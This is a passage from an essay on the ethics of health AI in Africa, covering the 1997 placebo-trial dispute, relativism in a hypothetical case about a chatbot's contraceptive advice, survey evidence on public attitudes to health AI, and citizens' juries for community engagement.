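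The dispute also changed the Declaration of Helsinki. Under the 2000 revision, which Mullally discusses in *Biomedical Research Ethics in Developing Countries*, researchers were supposed to compare new treatments with the best current ones and use placebos only where no proven treatment existed. A year later the World Medical Association added a note that allowed placebos for compelling scientific reasons, which is close to what Varmus and Satcher had argued. The Declaration isn't law, and since 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration has not required foreign drug trials to follow it.

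A better code for clinical trials did little for women who weren't enrolled in them. In *Research, Therapy, and Bioethical Hegemony* (2008), Claire Wendland, who had clinical experience in Malawi, argues that the debate helped preserve inequalities of power and money by treating research and ordinary treatment as ethically separate.

In 1997, then, "local standards" was an argument for giving participants less. The local standard was the care poor patients happened to get, and its defenders did not claim that it reflected Ugandan or Thai values. Abdool Karim, a South African AIDS researcher, told the Mail & Guardian that his country had two standards of care, because most private hospitals offered the American treatment and most rural ones didn't. The standard a patient got there depended on private cover rather than cultural values.

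Bayer concludes that both sides were applying agreed principles in very different conditions, and that the dispute wasn't about local values. He seems to be right about most of the defenders, who could say that a trial anywhere must leave participants no worse off than they would otherwise have been and must offer their country a real benefit. This principle is weaker than Angell's but just as universal. According to *Review of 'Ethics and AIDS in Africa'*, the philosopher Anton van Niekerk explains the dispute as one between duties and consequences, and people on both sides of that divide usually think their theory applies to everyone. But Angell had identified a real danger, because the weaker principle gives sponsors a reason to run trials wherever patients have least.

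Health AI carries the same danger. A company could test a tool in districts with no radiologist and give the comparison group nothing, on the grounds that they would have had nothing anyway. Studdert and Brennan suggest that ethics committees first ask whether the treatment already has proven benefits. The AI Consult trial does well on this test, since nobody knew whether the tool made patients healthier. Withholding X-ray software from a comparison group would be harder to justify, because the WHO already endorses it for TB screening.

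### Macklin's case against relativism

To apply a simple version of relativism, the ministry would first have to decide which society's moral code counts. If the district's code counts, the chatbot should refuse. But the majority in the district may be a minority in the country, and the unmarried women may share more beliefs with their friends in the capital than with their parents.

Relativism also supports tolerance less than people often assume. A foreign donor whose culture holds that everyone should have contraceptive advice would be following its own code if it paid for a chatbot that gives this advice, even where the local culture objects. A relativist could reply that visitors must follow the local code. That rule works for a traveller, but less well for software built in one country, hosted in another and used in a third.

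Critics add that relativists have no basis for saying their own society is wrong. Most relativists deny that they need a universal standard to do this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*. For example, an unmarried woman could appeal to her neighbours' own belief that people should protect each other from disease. This is a good reply, but it makes her claim depend on whether her neighbours hold that belief.

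The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argues in *Against Relativism* (1999) that if ethics is relative to culture, there can be no fundamental human rights. This is a serious objection to relativism, though a determined relativist could accept that there are no such rights. In *Ethical Relativism in a Multicultural Society*, which is more practical, she accepts that respect for diversity requires tolerance but thinks too much tolerance can harm patients. She therefore proposes that doctors work out which values are culturally relative and which rest on a universal principle. Her conception of justice as equality also limits which practices doctors have to respect.

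Macklin's method would let the district decide questions of manners, such as how formally the chatbot addresses an older woman. It probably rules out refusing contraceptive advice to someone unmarried, because the refusal can cause serious harm and because a married woman who asked the same question would get an answer.

People in the majority could reply that chastity is a universal principle too. A pastor or imam who thinks sex outside marriage is wrong usually thinks it is wrong everywhere, so defending the majority's request on relativist grounds would misrepresent their view. The majority and Macklin agree that some standards hold everywhere but disagree about which ones, and her case against relativism can't settle that disagreement by itself.

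### Wiredu on what people share

Kwasi Wiredu, the Ghanaian philosopher who debated Akan ideas of personhood with Gyekye, defended universal standards from an African starting point. In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), he argued that people from different cultures must share some ways of thinking, because they can translate each other's languages and argue with each other. He thought every society's ethics needs what he called sympathetic impartiality, which means that before acting, people imagine themselves in the position of those affected and ask whether they could welcome the result. He distinguished this from customs such as etiquette and ritual, which can vary without anyone being mistaken.

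The test is harder to apply than it looks, partly because people can imagine themselves in someone else's place while keeping their own beliefs. A father in the district might imagine himself as an unmarried woman and sincerely say that he would welcome the refusal because it would keep him from sin. If he also imagined having her beliefs and facing her risks, he would find the refusal much harder to welcome. The test also has to concern people's interests rather than just what they want, or a doctor would have to prescribe antibiotics to every patient with a cold who asked for them. But the father and the woman may disagree about what her interests are.

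Wiredu also disliked simple majority rule. He admired the traditional Ashanti practice in which councils kept talking until even those who still disagreed were willing to go along with the decision. By that standard, the ministry doesn't yet have a decision, because it has only a majority. More discussion would help only if unmarried women could speak freely, which they may not be able to do in front of their elders.

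### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The ministry might try to avoid these arguments by looking for rules that people accept for different reasons. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described this approach in the 1940s, when UNESCO was consulting thinkers from many traditions about human rights. He observed that people with opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as they didn't have to agree on the reasons for them. The American philosopher John Rawls later developed a related idea called overlapping consensus.

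Much of the chatbot's behaviour could rest on this kind of agreement. An imam, a Catholic nurse and an atheist doctor could all accept that the chatbot must not lie, must explain how HIV spreads, and must tell a woman who is bleeding heavily to go to a clinic. They wouldn't have to choose between the Quran, the Bible and principlism, or between Metz and Gyekye.

But the approach fails on the question the ministry needs answered, because people in the district disagree about the rule itself. They might compromise by having the chatbot refer unmarried women to a nurse. That would be tolerable if the nurse were nearby and discreet, but bad for a woman who needs emergency contraception, because the pills work better the sooner she takes them and are of little use after about five days.

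### A fixed minimum with local choice above it

Another position is that every person can claim a minimum set of guarantees, with the rest left to local choice. For research, Studdert and Brennan describe guarantees that apply across borders and are not negotiable. A study needs a sound design, qualified researchers, a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, and free and informed consent. When the researchers come from abroad, the study must also promise a significant benefit to the host population. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, in *Ethical Issues in International Research* (2001), likewise treats its requirements as a minimum and encourages host countries to give participants more protection. According to the National Academies, US regulators let American researchers follow a host country's own procedures if those procedures provide substantially equivalent protection.

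A universal minimum answers Angell's worry about exploitation, because local choice can add to its protections but can't remove them. It is difficult to decide what the minimum should contain. Studdert and Brennan hesitated over whether to include the sponsoring country's standard of care, because they feared this would leave little or no room for placebo trials in poor countries.

The outcome for the chatbot depends almost entirely on whether the minimum includes health information for adults who ask for it. If it does, the chatbot must answer unmarried women, though the district could still decide that it shouldn't raise contraception unless a user asks, or that its answers should mention abstinence as one option. If the minimum doesn't include health information, the majority's view prevails.

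African governments have already agreed on a relevant minimum. The Maputo Protocol, a 2003 African Union treaty ratified by more than 40 states, gives women, married or not, the right to control their fertility and choose any method of contraception. An official who used the treaty to overrule the district could not fairly be accused of importing Western ethics. But Uganda ratified it with a reservation about women controlling their fertility regardless of marital status, so the consensus is weakest on the point at issue. Agreement among governments also does not prove that a standard is right.

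### Can a fair procedure settle it?

If people can't agree on the answer, perhaps they can agree on a fair way of reaching one. The best-known proposal in health policy is accountability for reasonableness, which the American philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for decisions about limiting care. It has four conditions:

1. Publicity: officials publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
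2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
3. Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and officials can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Regulation: someone makes sure that officials meet the other conditions.

The WHO used this framework in its campaign to get three million people onto HIV treatment by 2005, and a project called REACT tried it in rural Tanzania. But Ujewe and van Staden argue in *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* (2021) that the framework is culturally loaded. It relies on Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which illness is a matter of justice because being ill limits what an individual can do with her life. They think most African ethics starts from people's responsibilities to each other. Among many groups in Nigeria, for example, male or older children inherit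 more but must also support their widowed mother and younger siblings.

They support this with evidence from the projects. Communities in Tanzania found the framework too technical, and some participants felt intimidated. Studies found that officials in Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia did not meet the four conditions in practice.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. People in Ohio might also find the procedure technical, and overworked officials anywhere may fail to publish their reasons. When patients in Malawi dropped out of HIV treatment, the most common cause was the cost of getting to the clinic, a problem that has little to do with Rawls's philosophy. Tanzanians also liked several features of the framework, including its openness about reasons and the chance to appeal.

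The contraception case provides a better argument for Ujewe and van Staden's conclusion. Most people in the district oppose the advice because they believe that sex outside marriage offends God. The usual liberal reading of the relevance condition excludes this reason, because fair-minded people of other faiths or none can't be expected to accept it. In a district where nearly everyone shares the faith, people will find that exclusion foreign, and it largely decides the case before discussion begins. But dropping the condition wouldn't be neutral either, since it would let the majority impose its religion on a woman who doesn't share it.

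The appeal condition has a more practical flaw. To challenge the refusal, a woman would have to tell officials that she is unmarried and wants contraception. The ministry could reduce the problem by letting a nurse or a women's organisation appeal without naming anyone.

Ujewe and van Staden allow that some principles may hold everywhere, as long as people apply them with local circumstances in mind, and they want to keep the useful parts of the framework. Their claim is again about different conditions, and it doesn't justify a district refusing care that the principles require.

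### What people value and what is right

The ministry can learn from the majority's request what most people in the district believe, but not whether they are right. If a campaign cut support for the refusal from 80% to 45%, a woman who got no advice would be harmed just as much. People in the majority don't think being right depends on how many people agree with them either. A pastor who lost the vote would still believe sex outside marriage was wrong.

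Finding out what people value can still change what the ministry ought to do. Suppose the ministry learned that many families would take away their daughters' phones if the chatbot discussed contraception. A frank chatbot might leave those women with less information than a discreet one. The ministry would have a good reason to make the service discreet, though it should be careful not to give a veto to everyone who makes a threat.

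People's reasons are often more useful than their votes. Some parents may fear that contraception will make it easier for men to exploit their daughters, and the chatbot could explain how to recognise coercion and where to get help. Others may believe, wrongly, that contraceptive pills cause permanent infertility, and the chatbot could correct this. A ministry that recorded only that 80% favoured refusal would miss both concerns.

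Many choices also have several acceptable answers, and a community's preferences can reasonably decide among them. These choices include the chatbot's language and tone, whether it quotes scripture, and which local organisations it recommends. On a pluralist view, two districts could choose differently without either being wrong.

The refusal is different because it stops an unmarried woman who disagrees with the majority from getting contraceptive advice and following her own beliefs, and she may become pregnant or ill. Women who agree with the majority don't need the refusal, since they can follow their beliefs by not asking. If the chatbot does answer, the majority loses something too, because people reasonably care about the moral character of the place where they live and may resent a public service that ignores it. But that loss seems smaller and easier to bear than hers. The ministry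 should therefore probably let the chatbot answer adults who ask.

The case also resembles the 1997 trials, in which scientists and governments defended a local standard that harmed mothers and babies in the placebo groups.

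## What surveys and interviews show about people's wishes

In the contraception case, the ministry heard only from people who came to its meetings. A survey could estimate how many others agree with them, and interviews could reveal their reasons. Several research teams have used these methods to study health AI in Africa. In the most comprehensive study, members of the public were more accepting of AI than the experts who often speak for them. But most participants across the studies were well educated, online, or already working in health or AI.

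### What each method can establish

A survey can estimate how many people in a group would give a certain answer, provided the researchers choose respondents at random or correct well for not doing so. It is worse at showing why people give that answer, because respondents mostly pick from answers that somebody else wrote. Interviews are better at revealing reasons, and may turn up a worry that no questionnaire would have listed. But interviews with 20 or 50 people chosen for their knowledge cannot show how common that worry is.

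Researchers can also run experiments inside a survey. They can measure the effect of a question's wording by randomly giving people different versions of it. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways, which shows which features they would give up to get others. *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations* used this method with South African students. They valued privacy and using their own language, but they also wanted personal advice and information about nearby clinics, which an assistant can't give without some of their data. Asking only whether they cared about privacy would not have revealed this conflict.

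All of these methods record what people say, often about tools they have never used. Someone who says she would trust an AI diagnosis may feel differently when the news is bad. Few patients declined to join the AI Consult trial, which fits with the high trust reported in surveys, but patients can agree to join a trial without wanting the tool.

### The Nteasee survey

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), whose title means "to understand" in the Ghanaian language Twi, combined a public survey with expert interviews. The team's 2024 paper on fairness drew on the same public survey. A survey company ran the survey online in November 2023, with 169 respondents in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa, and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda.

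| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They would be likely to trust a diagnosis or other health intervention that used AI | 74–78%, depending on the wording |
| AI is likely to be a force for health empowerment in their country | 72% |
| They have some concern about AI in health | 89% |
| They are moderately, very or extremely concerned | 47% |
| AI is likely to empower high-income countries at Africa's expense | 66% |
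| They see at least a possible connection between AI and colonialism | 45% |
| They would still use a tool that is less accurate for one group of people | 33% (another 35% said it depends) |

Most respondents trusted AI with their health, and most also expected rich countries to gain from it at Africa's expense. These views are compatible, since a patient can want X-ray software for her clinic and still resent that the profits go abroad. A ministry that looked only at the trust figure might wrongly conclude that people don't care who owns the tools.

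The trust question was also about a diagnosis made "at least in part" by AI, so many people may have imagined a doctor checking it. The figure is weak evidence of how many would trust a diagnosis made by software alone.

The survey included an experiment on foreign ownership. The team told 335 respondents that an international organisation called HealthMax was collecting data in their country to develop AI tools, and told the other 337 that a local organisation called HealthMax Afrique was doing so. In the international group, 56% rated privacy concerns as high or very high, compared with 46% in the local group. Positive ratings were about 5% higher on average for the local version. Ratings of the two projects on data colonialism or exploitation did not differ significantly.

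Because the team assigned the versions at random, the label probably caused the difference in privacy concern. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a 10-point difference is about 7.5 points, so the true effect among people like these could be small or quite large. The team could also have missed a real difference of a few points on exploitation.

It is harder to say why the local label did so little to reduce fears of exploitation. People may not have seen foreign data collection as exploitative, or they may have thought a local company would exploit them just as much. The experiment changed only who collected the data, and a stronger test would vary who profits and who can refuse.

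Asiedu and colleagues also tested whether people want culturally tailored advice. They showed each respondent a chatbot's reply to a sick person, then a version for someone in a village in the respondent's country, then one for a Muslim woman in that village. Of the respondents, 54% found the local information helpful, 45% found the additions about gender and religion very helpful, and 16% found those additions unhelpful. This is weak evidence about what Muslim women in villages want, since 60% of the respondents were men and all were answering on behalf of an imaginary person.

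### Who was left out

Asiedu and colleagues ran their survey online and, to get informed answers, screened people for schooling, English and familiarity with AI. Both choices left out many people. About 70% of respondents had a university degree, almost half were in their twenties, and more than half had used AI. The researchers acknowledge that the findings may not generalise.

The usual margin of error doesn't capture this problem. For a percentage from a random sample, the 95% margin is

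1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 125 people and an answer that half of them give, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 125), or about 8.8 percentage points. The true figure for Kenya could then easily be anywhere from 41% to 59%. (The paper gives a margin of 7 to 8 points for each country, which is right for Nigeria's 169 respondents but a bit low for the others.) For all 672 people it is about 3.8 points.

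The formula uses only the answers and the number of people who gave them, so it doesn't account for people who had no chance of being asked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fifth of a country's adults could pass the screening, and that 75% of them trust health AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. The national figure would then be 47%. A survey of 100,000 people who passed the screening would give a very precise estimate of 75%, which is 28 points too high for the country.

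The sample is therefore decent evidence about young, educated internet users, who may be the first to use a health chatbot on their own phones. They are less like the patients of a rural clinic, who may encounter AI without choosing to use it.

### What newer surveys add

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives a better idea of what the wider public thinks. In early 2025, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 28,333 adults outside the United States, interviewing respondents in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa face to face. The figures below come from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

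| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard or read nothing about AI | 49% | 32% | 34% |
| More excited than concerned | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| More concerned than excited | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 42% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 54% | 46% | 64% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | 62% | 79% | 50% |
| Trust China to regulate AI | 61% | 79% | 57% |

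About half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI, so Nteasee's screening would probably have excluded them for that reason alone. The wider public was much more ambivalent than Nteasee's respondents. In all three countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited, but more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

Some of this difference probably comes from who took part. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in about half of the 25 countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned, and that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. Nteasee's sample was well educated and familiar with AI, so it may well have leaned positive. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, not in health care, and a Kenyan who worries about AI taking jobs may still want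 it to read her X-ray.

Nigerians were far more likely to trust the United States or China to regulate AI than to trust Nigeria, while South Africans trusted their own country most. Many respondents had heard nothing about AI, so their answers may mostly reflect how they feel about these governments in general. Even so, the answers are a reason not to assume that Africans want African rules, and a Nigerian official who says that the public wants national control of AI would need evidence for it.

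Online surveys give a more positive picture. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports on a survey by the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a Saudi foundation, which covered 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. In it, 92% of Nigerian and Ghanaian respondents said AI matters daily. ITWeb's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings* puts Kenya first for using AI, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding unless the ranking mostly covers people who are already online. Khusoko (2026) reports that only 35% of Kenyans and 41% of Nigerians have internet access, and that the online samples for the Reuters Institute's yearly news survey in those countries lean towards young, urban English speakers.

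*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, with collaborators in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa. Patients generally supported AI but preferred systems whose outputs could be explained and wanted doctors to lead decisions. The hospitals surveyed patients who were convenient to reach, so the results don't represent any country. They also exclude people who can't get to a hospital, who may have no source of advice other than a chatbot.

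Much of the newer African research covers people who work in health care or are training to. Adigwe and Onavbavba (2026), in *Perception of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications*, surveyed health professionals across all six of Nigeria's zones. *Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* covers two health districts in Cameroon. Alhassan, Issahaku and colleagues (2026), in *Awareness and attitudes regarding artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, surveyed 296 students in Ghana. These studies are useful for planning training, but the views of health workers and students are poor evidence of what patients want.

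None of these newer surveys repeated Nteasee's questions with a similar sample, so it is unclear whether trust in health AI has risen or fallen since 2023. The main new finding is that much of the public in these countries has no settled opinion about AI, because many people have barely heard of it.

### Why experts and the public differ

For the other half of Nteasee, the team interviewed 50 experts for 90 to 120 minutes each. The experts lived in and outside Africa and included doctors, AI researchers and public health specialists. The team chose them from 445 volunteers, mainly by experience and field.

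The experts thought AI could reduce paperwork, support diagnosis where specialists are scarce, and give anonymous advice on stigmatised subjects such as HIV. But they also talked a lot about mistrust, which they blamed on colonial history, misunderstanding of the technology and a lack of accountability. A Nigerian doctor said that things from the Global North "are viewed with a lot of skepticism". *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey of people at African institutions, similarly found that only 10% were highly confident that AI policies in their country or workplace were inclusive.

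One explanation for the gap is that experts misjudge the public. Many of their comments in *Nteasee* were predictions about how other people would react, for example that some patients would refuse to trust a machine. Surveys measure attitudes, so a survey should normally outweigh a doctor's impression. However, the doctor may have been thinking of rural patients who couldn't have taken this survey. The results show at most that experts underestimate trust among educated people who use the internet.

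The other explanation is that experts see risks the public hasn't encountered yet, and the chatbot exercise partly supports this. The team asked respondents to imagine three days of fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting, and showed them a real chatbot's reply. The reply listed flu, pneumonia, food poisoning and even cancer, but not malaria, which a nurse in Ghana or Nigeria would probably test for first. The chatbot still left out malaria when the user mentioned living in a village in the respondent's country. Yet 79% of respondents thought their diagnosis was on the list, and 61% called the reply fully accurate.

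The chatbot also told the user to see a doctor as soon as possible, and most current models would probably mention malaria. But people who don't know what a fluent answer leaves out can't consider the omission when they say they trust it. Asiedu and colleagues warn that the ratings measure how people perceived the reply, not how accurate it was.

Both explanations may be right, because the experts made different kinds of claim. The public is the better authority on whether people resent foreign technology. But someone has to test a tool to find out whether it works worse for speakers of a minority language, because neither an expert's suspicion nor the public's confidence can settle that. None of the 50 experts said they specialised in AI safety or responsible AI, so they could be wrong about the risks too.

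Part of the gap between experts and the public may reflect different questions rather than disagreement. The team asked experts whether AI would perform differently for various groups in Africa, but asked members of the public how it would perform for them. A graduate in Accra can, without contradicting herself, expect a tool to work well for her and badly for a farmer who can't read. Among respondents, 32% expected their own literacy to make AI work better for them.

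Google funded the study, and all its authors are or were Google employees. Public acceptance is convenient for a company that develops health AI, though the paper also reports that most respondents expected rich countries to gain at Africa's expense. To close the gap, Asiedu and colleagues recommend involving local people in research and teaching the public about AI's benefits and possible unfairness. Education would help someone who doesn't realise that a chatbot can miss malaria, but it may not change the mind of someone who knows this and would use the chatbot anyway because the nearest clinic is a day away, a choice that may not be a mistake.

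### Interviews from 2026

Two interview studies published in 2026 add detail about what people involved with these tools want. In *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, King, Oseku and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 59 people on AI for maternal, sexual and reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 2022 and 2025, they heard from 16 people at a round table, 10 in individual interviews, 26 in workshops, and seven members of a community advisory board in Uganda.

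The participants wanted AI to fill in where skilled staff are missing and to pick out the patients who need help first. A man at a Kenyan non-profit said that, without such sorting, staff answering messages in order could work through 90 routine questions before reaching an urgent one. Participants also wanted tools in local languages, a say for communities in the design, and a guarantee that AI would support health workers without replacing them. They worried about privacy, cost, biased data, and patients who would rely on a chatbot when they should see a doctor.

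The advisory board's suggestions were the most specific. One member thought AI could help fishermen, who move around too much to rely on ordinary clinics. Another wanted to involve traditional birth attendants, whom some communities value highly. A retired teacher said that some people would rather talk to someone they know, even without medical training, than go to a health centre when the nurse they know is away. A member also proposed including male partners in efforts to raise awareness about pregnancy.

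The board's views are weak evidence of what the community wants. Its seven members included a senior nurse, a civil servant and two heads of non-governmental organisations. The discussion was in English and began with a 45-minute presentation on AI and how to use it responsibly. Some explanation was necessary, but the presenters may also have suggested the answers. A citizens' jury also informs people first, but it normally hears from witnesses who disagree. King and colleagues acknowledge that their participants resembled the researchers in age, education and exposure to AI. The team also checked its early findings at two AI meetings and with a British government unit, but these checks were unlikely to show whether patients agreed.

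Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, seven of them in Africa, for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. The interviewees wanted human review of AI output, training in ethics, and tools that fit local languages and customs. Several treated fairness and inclusion as much the same thing, and Oguine and colleagues heard something similar from their experts.

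The interviews are most informative about the practitioners' own work. One described a colleague's model as 99% accurate but not very useful. Another had made up their own ethical principles because the country had no law on the subject. A Kenyan participant said of regulation, "Innovators are at kilometer ten, and the regulators are just starting to run." If these accounts are typical, developers' personal values are already shaping some health tools, regardless of what the public thinks.

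The studies by King and colleagues and by Baka and colleagues both conclude that developers should design AI together with local communities. This may be good advice, but the two studies aren't independent evidence for it. Canada's International Development Research Centre helps fund the research hub behind King and colleagues' study. It also funded the project that Baka and colleagues worked on, and they recruited participants from the centre's grantees. People in the same funding network may have learned to recommend the same things. The desire for human oversight has better support, because the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues also wanted doctors in charge.

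These studies leave the hardest questions about family and consent mostly unanswered. Nteasee asked about trust, benefits, bias and colonialism, but not about who should decide when a patient and her relatives disagree. Researchers could find out by using Afrobarometer's (2026) standard survey method, which involves face-to-face interviews in the respondent's chosen language and national samples of 1,200 to 2,400 people. A random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points and would include people who have no internet access or can't read English.

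The interviewers would have to speak to women out of their relatives' hearing. Otherwise, when asked about telling husbands, women could give their husbands' views instead of their own. The interviewers would also have to explain health AI in a few minutes to people who had never heard of it, and the answers might depend heavily on their explanation.

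## Community engagement and citizens' juries

Surveys such as Nteasee mostly record what people think of health AI before anyone has explained much about it. A citizens' jury gives participants days instead of minutes to consider the issue. The organisers choose a small group to reflect a population, and the jurors hear evidence, question experts, discuss the problem with each other and give a verdict.

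Community engagement means involving the people a project affects in its decisions. Citizens' juries are one way to do this, and others include public meetings, workshops and advisory boards. In any of these, the organisers have to define the community, choose who takes part, inform them, let them deliberate, get a decision and report back. Each step can go wrong, and a good discussion can't make up for choosing the wrong participants.

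### Advice or power

Before community engagement begins, somebody decides how much power the participants will have. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks levels of participant power on a ladder with eight rungs. She was writing about city planning in the United States, so the health AI examples in this table are not hers.

| Rung | What participants can do | Example from health AI |
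|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Patients own and manage a chatbot service |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold most of the seats where decisions are made | A council with a patient majority can stop a tool |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with those in power | A hospital and a patients' group must both approve a tool |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while others keep the right to decide | An advisory board that the project team picked |
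| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | A survey or a one-day workshop |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | A poster says that the clinic uses AI |
| 1–2. Manipulation and therapy | Nothing, because the aim is to change the participants | A meeting to cure people of their distrust of AI |

Arnstein called the top three rungs of her ladder citizen power, the next three tokenism and the bottom two nonparticipation. Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a set of extracts from her article, includes her example of placation, in which officials put a few handpicked people on a board.

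The seven-member board in Uganda that advised researchers on AI for maternal health belongs on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation, placation. Most citizens' juries do too, because the organisers can ignore the verdict. A jury reaches the sixth rung, partnership, only if the organisers agree beforehand to follow its verdict or negotiate over it.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification. It ranks participation by how much power people have, regardless of the quality of their advice, so a badly informed council with a veto ranks above a jury that has studied the evidence for two weeks. Giving a community more power also doesn't always benefit every member, since a majority can use that power against someone's rights.

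### Defining the community

Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa* why AI makes the first step of community engagement harder. In an ordinary vaccine trial, the researchers know who the participants are and where they live. AI researchers often reuse data others collected, so they may never meet the people it came from. The data may also come from several sources, such as clinics, social media, government databases and companies.

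A team might train a model on records from three city hospitals to predict which pregnant women will miss appointments, and a ministry might then use it in rural clinics. The "community" could be the women in the records, the women whose appointments the model will affect, or the nurses who will act on its predictions, and these groups may hardly overlap.

Nankya and colleagues add that each source of data may have its own rules for engagement. The H3Africa genetics programme has some, for example, but AI researchers probably don't know them. Nankya and colleagues ask, without answering, whether researchers should find every set of rules that might apply or whether AI needs its own. It seems sensible to start with the people the tool will affect, because they will suffer most from its mistakes. The women in the hospital records still have a claim, but it mainly concerns consent and a share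 in the benefits.

Some people are missing from both the training data and the community meetings. Nankya and colleagues cite figures showing that 92% of women's employment in sub-Saharan Africa is informal, and official data collection tends to miss informal workers. A market trader may therefore not appear in the training data, and she may also be unable to attend a meeting during working hours. Developers also rarely have training text in Africa's smaller languages. Someone who speaks only one of these languages may get a worse chatbot and be unable to complain about it in a workshop. More recordings and text would help, but Nankya and colleagues warn that some communities may not want their language captured, so developers need permission first.

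Funders can also settle the important questions before the community hears about the project. Much global health research in Africa depends on money from richer countries, and the funders influence what gets studied. If a funder has already paid for a chatbot, people can suggest changes to it but can hardly ask for another nurse instead. Nankya and colleagues want communities involved from the conception of the research, in a way that is "more consultative than educative", so that people feel like partners. But consultation is two rungs below partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and people can feel like partners without having the power to refuse anything.

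The AI4PEP network, which uses AI to prepare for epidemics, shows that community engagement depends heavily on whom a project counts as its community. According to *Democratising Artificial Intelligence for Pandemic Preparedness and Global Governance*, the network works in 16 countries and describes its projects as led from the Global South. However, York University in Canada hosts its secretariat. In Ethiopia, the network's Haqila app supports more than 1,500 community health workers and picks up reports of sudden limb weakness, a possible sign of polio. AI4D's *Haqila App* describes the app as designed "for and with" frontline health workers.

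In Senegal, the network's 3S platform monitors for diseases that pass between animals and people. Its three districts include Saraya, a mining area where many people cross the border, according to AI4D's *Enhancing surveillance with the Surveillance-Santé-Sénégal (3S) platform*. The Senegalese team holds interactive sessions and plans more, according to York University's *Empowering communities through AI*. York University's *York researchers lead AI initiative to change future of global health* states that local researchers, communities and values inform the network's work at every step.

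The network wrote these descriptions itself, and it doesn't explain which decisions residents made or whether they could have refused the software. Working with health workers probably makes an app easier to use, but health workers and the people they monitor can want different things. A nurse in Saraya wants early warning of an outbreak, while a migrant miner may fear that a warning will close the mine or bring officials to check his papers. A team that consulted only the nurse would not learn about the miner's fear.

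### Choosing who takes part

Someone can speak for a community because its members chose her, because she resembles them, or because she has lived through the problem. A village chief may have authority without knowing what it is like to be pregnant with HIV. An activist who has been pregnant with HIV knows this but may hold stronger views than most patients. Jurors are supposed to resemble the population, but nobody elected them, so they can't make promises on their neighbours' behalf.

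Five juries on health data or health AI show how differently organisers choose people.

| Place and year | Question | Jurors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and Coventry, 2019 | Should AI explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate? | Two juries of 18, who answered adverts | 5 days each |
| Greater Manchester, 2022 | How should lung cancer patients consent to research on their anonymised data? | 24, mostly reached through patient and community networks | 2 days |
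| Kampala, 2022 | Should researchers use electronic medical records, and on what conditions? | 15, who applied through hospitals and clinics | 2 days |
| Australia, 2023 | When, if ever, should AI detect or diagnose disease? | 30, from random invitations | 18 days, mostly online |

The Australian jury came closest to a random sample. A recruitment agency posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). Only 109 eligible people replied, or 1.8%. The agency then used an algorithm to pick a group that matched the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. This corrects for having too many graduates among those who replied, but not for their probably being more interested in AI or more public-spirited than their neighbours. The agency also excluded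 anyone who couldn't take part in English, which would rule out a great many people in Uganda.

The organisers of the Manchester and Coventry juries advertised mainly on a job website and got 451 applications for 36 places. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that they matched the jurors to the English population and to a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. The second match is a good idea because a jury can reflect the population in age and sex and still consist of people who are enthusiastic about automated decisions.

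In Kampala, the organisers took applications for two months and selected 15 people, according to the University of Liverpool's *Postcard* (2022). They included people living with HIV, health facility staff, patient representatives and students, according to Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke's *Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (2026). These people knew something about medical records, but a farmer who rarely reaches a clinic had little chance of taking part. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke found that most such processes in Africa, with the exceptions of Malawi and the Gambia, choose participants deliberately, partly because organisers lack the population data for a lottery.

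Two workshops on health data and AI in 2024 are a clearer case of involving the wrong people for the purpose. The University of Cambridge's *Equitable, trustworthy and safe research in healthcare technology, data and artificial intelligence* says the workshops explored the public's views. In Cambridge, 18 people volunteered from the local community. In Kampala, the 16 participants were medical students, students in related health fields and specialist doctors. A student and trainee surgeons' network helped recruit them.

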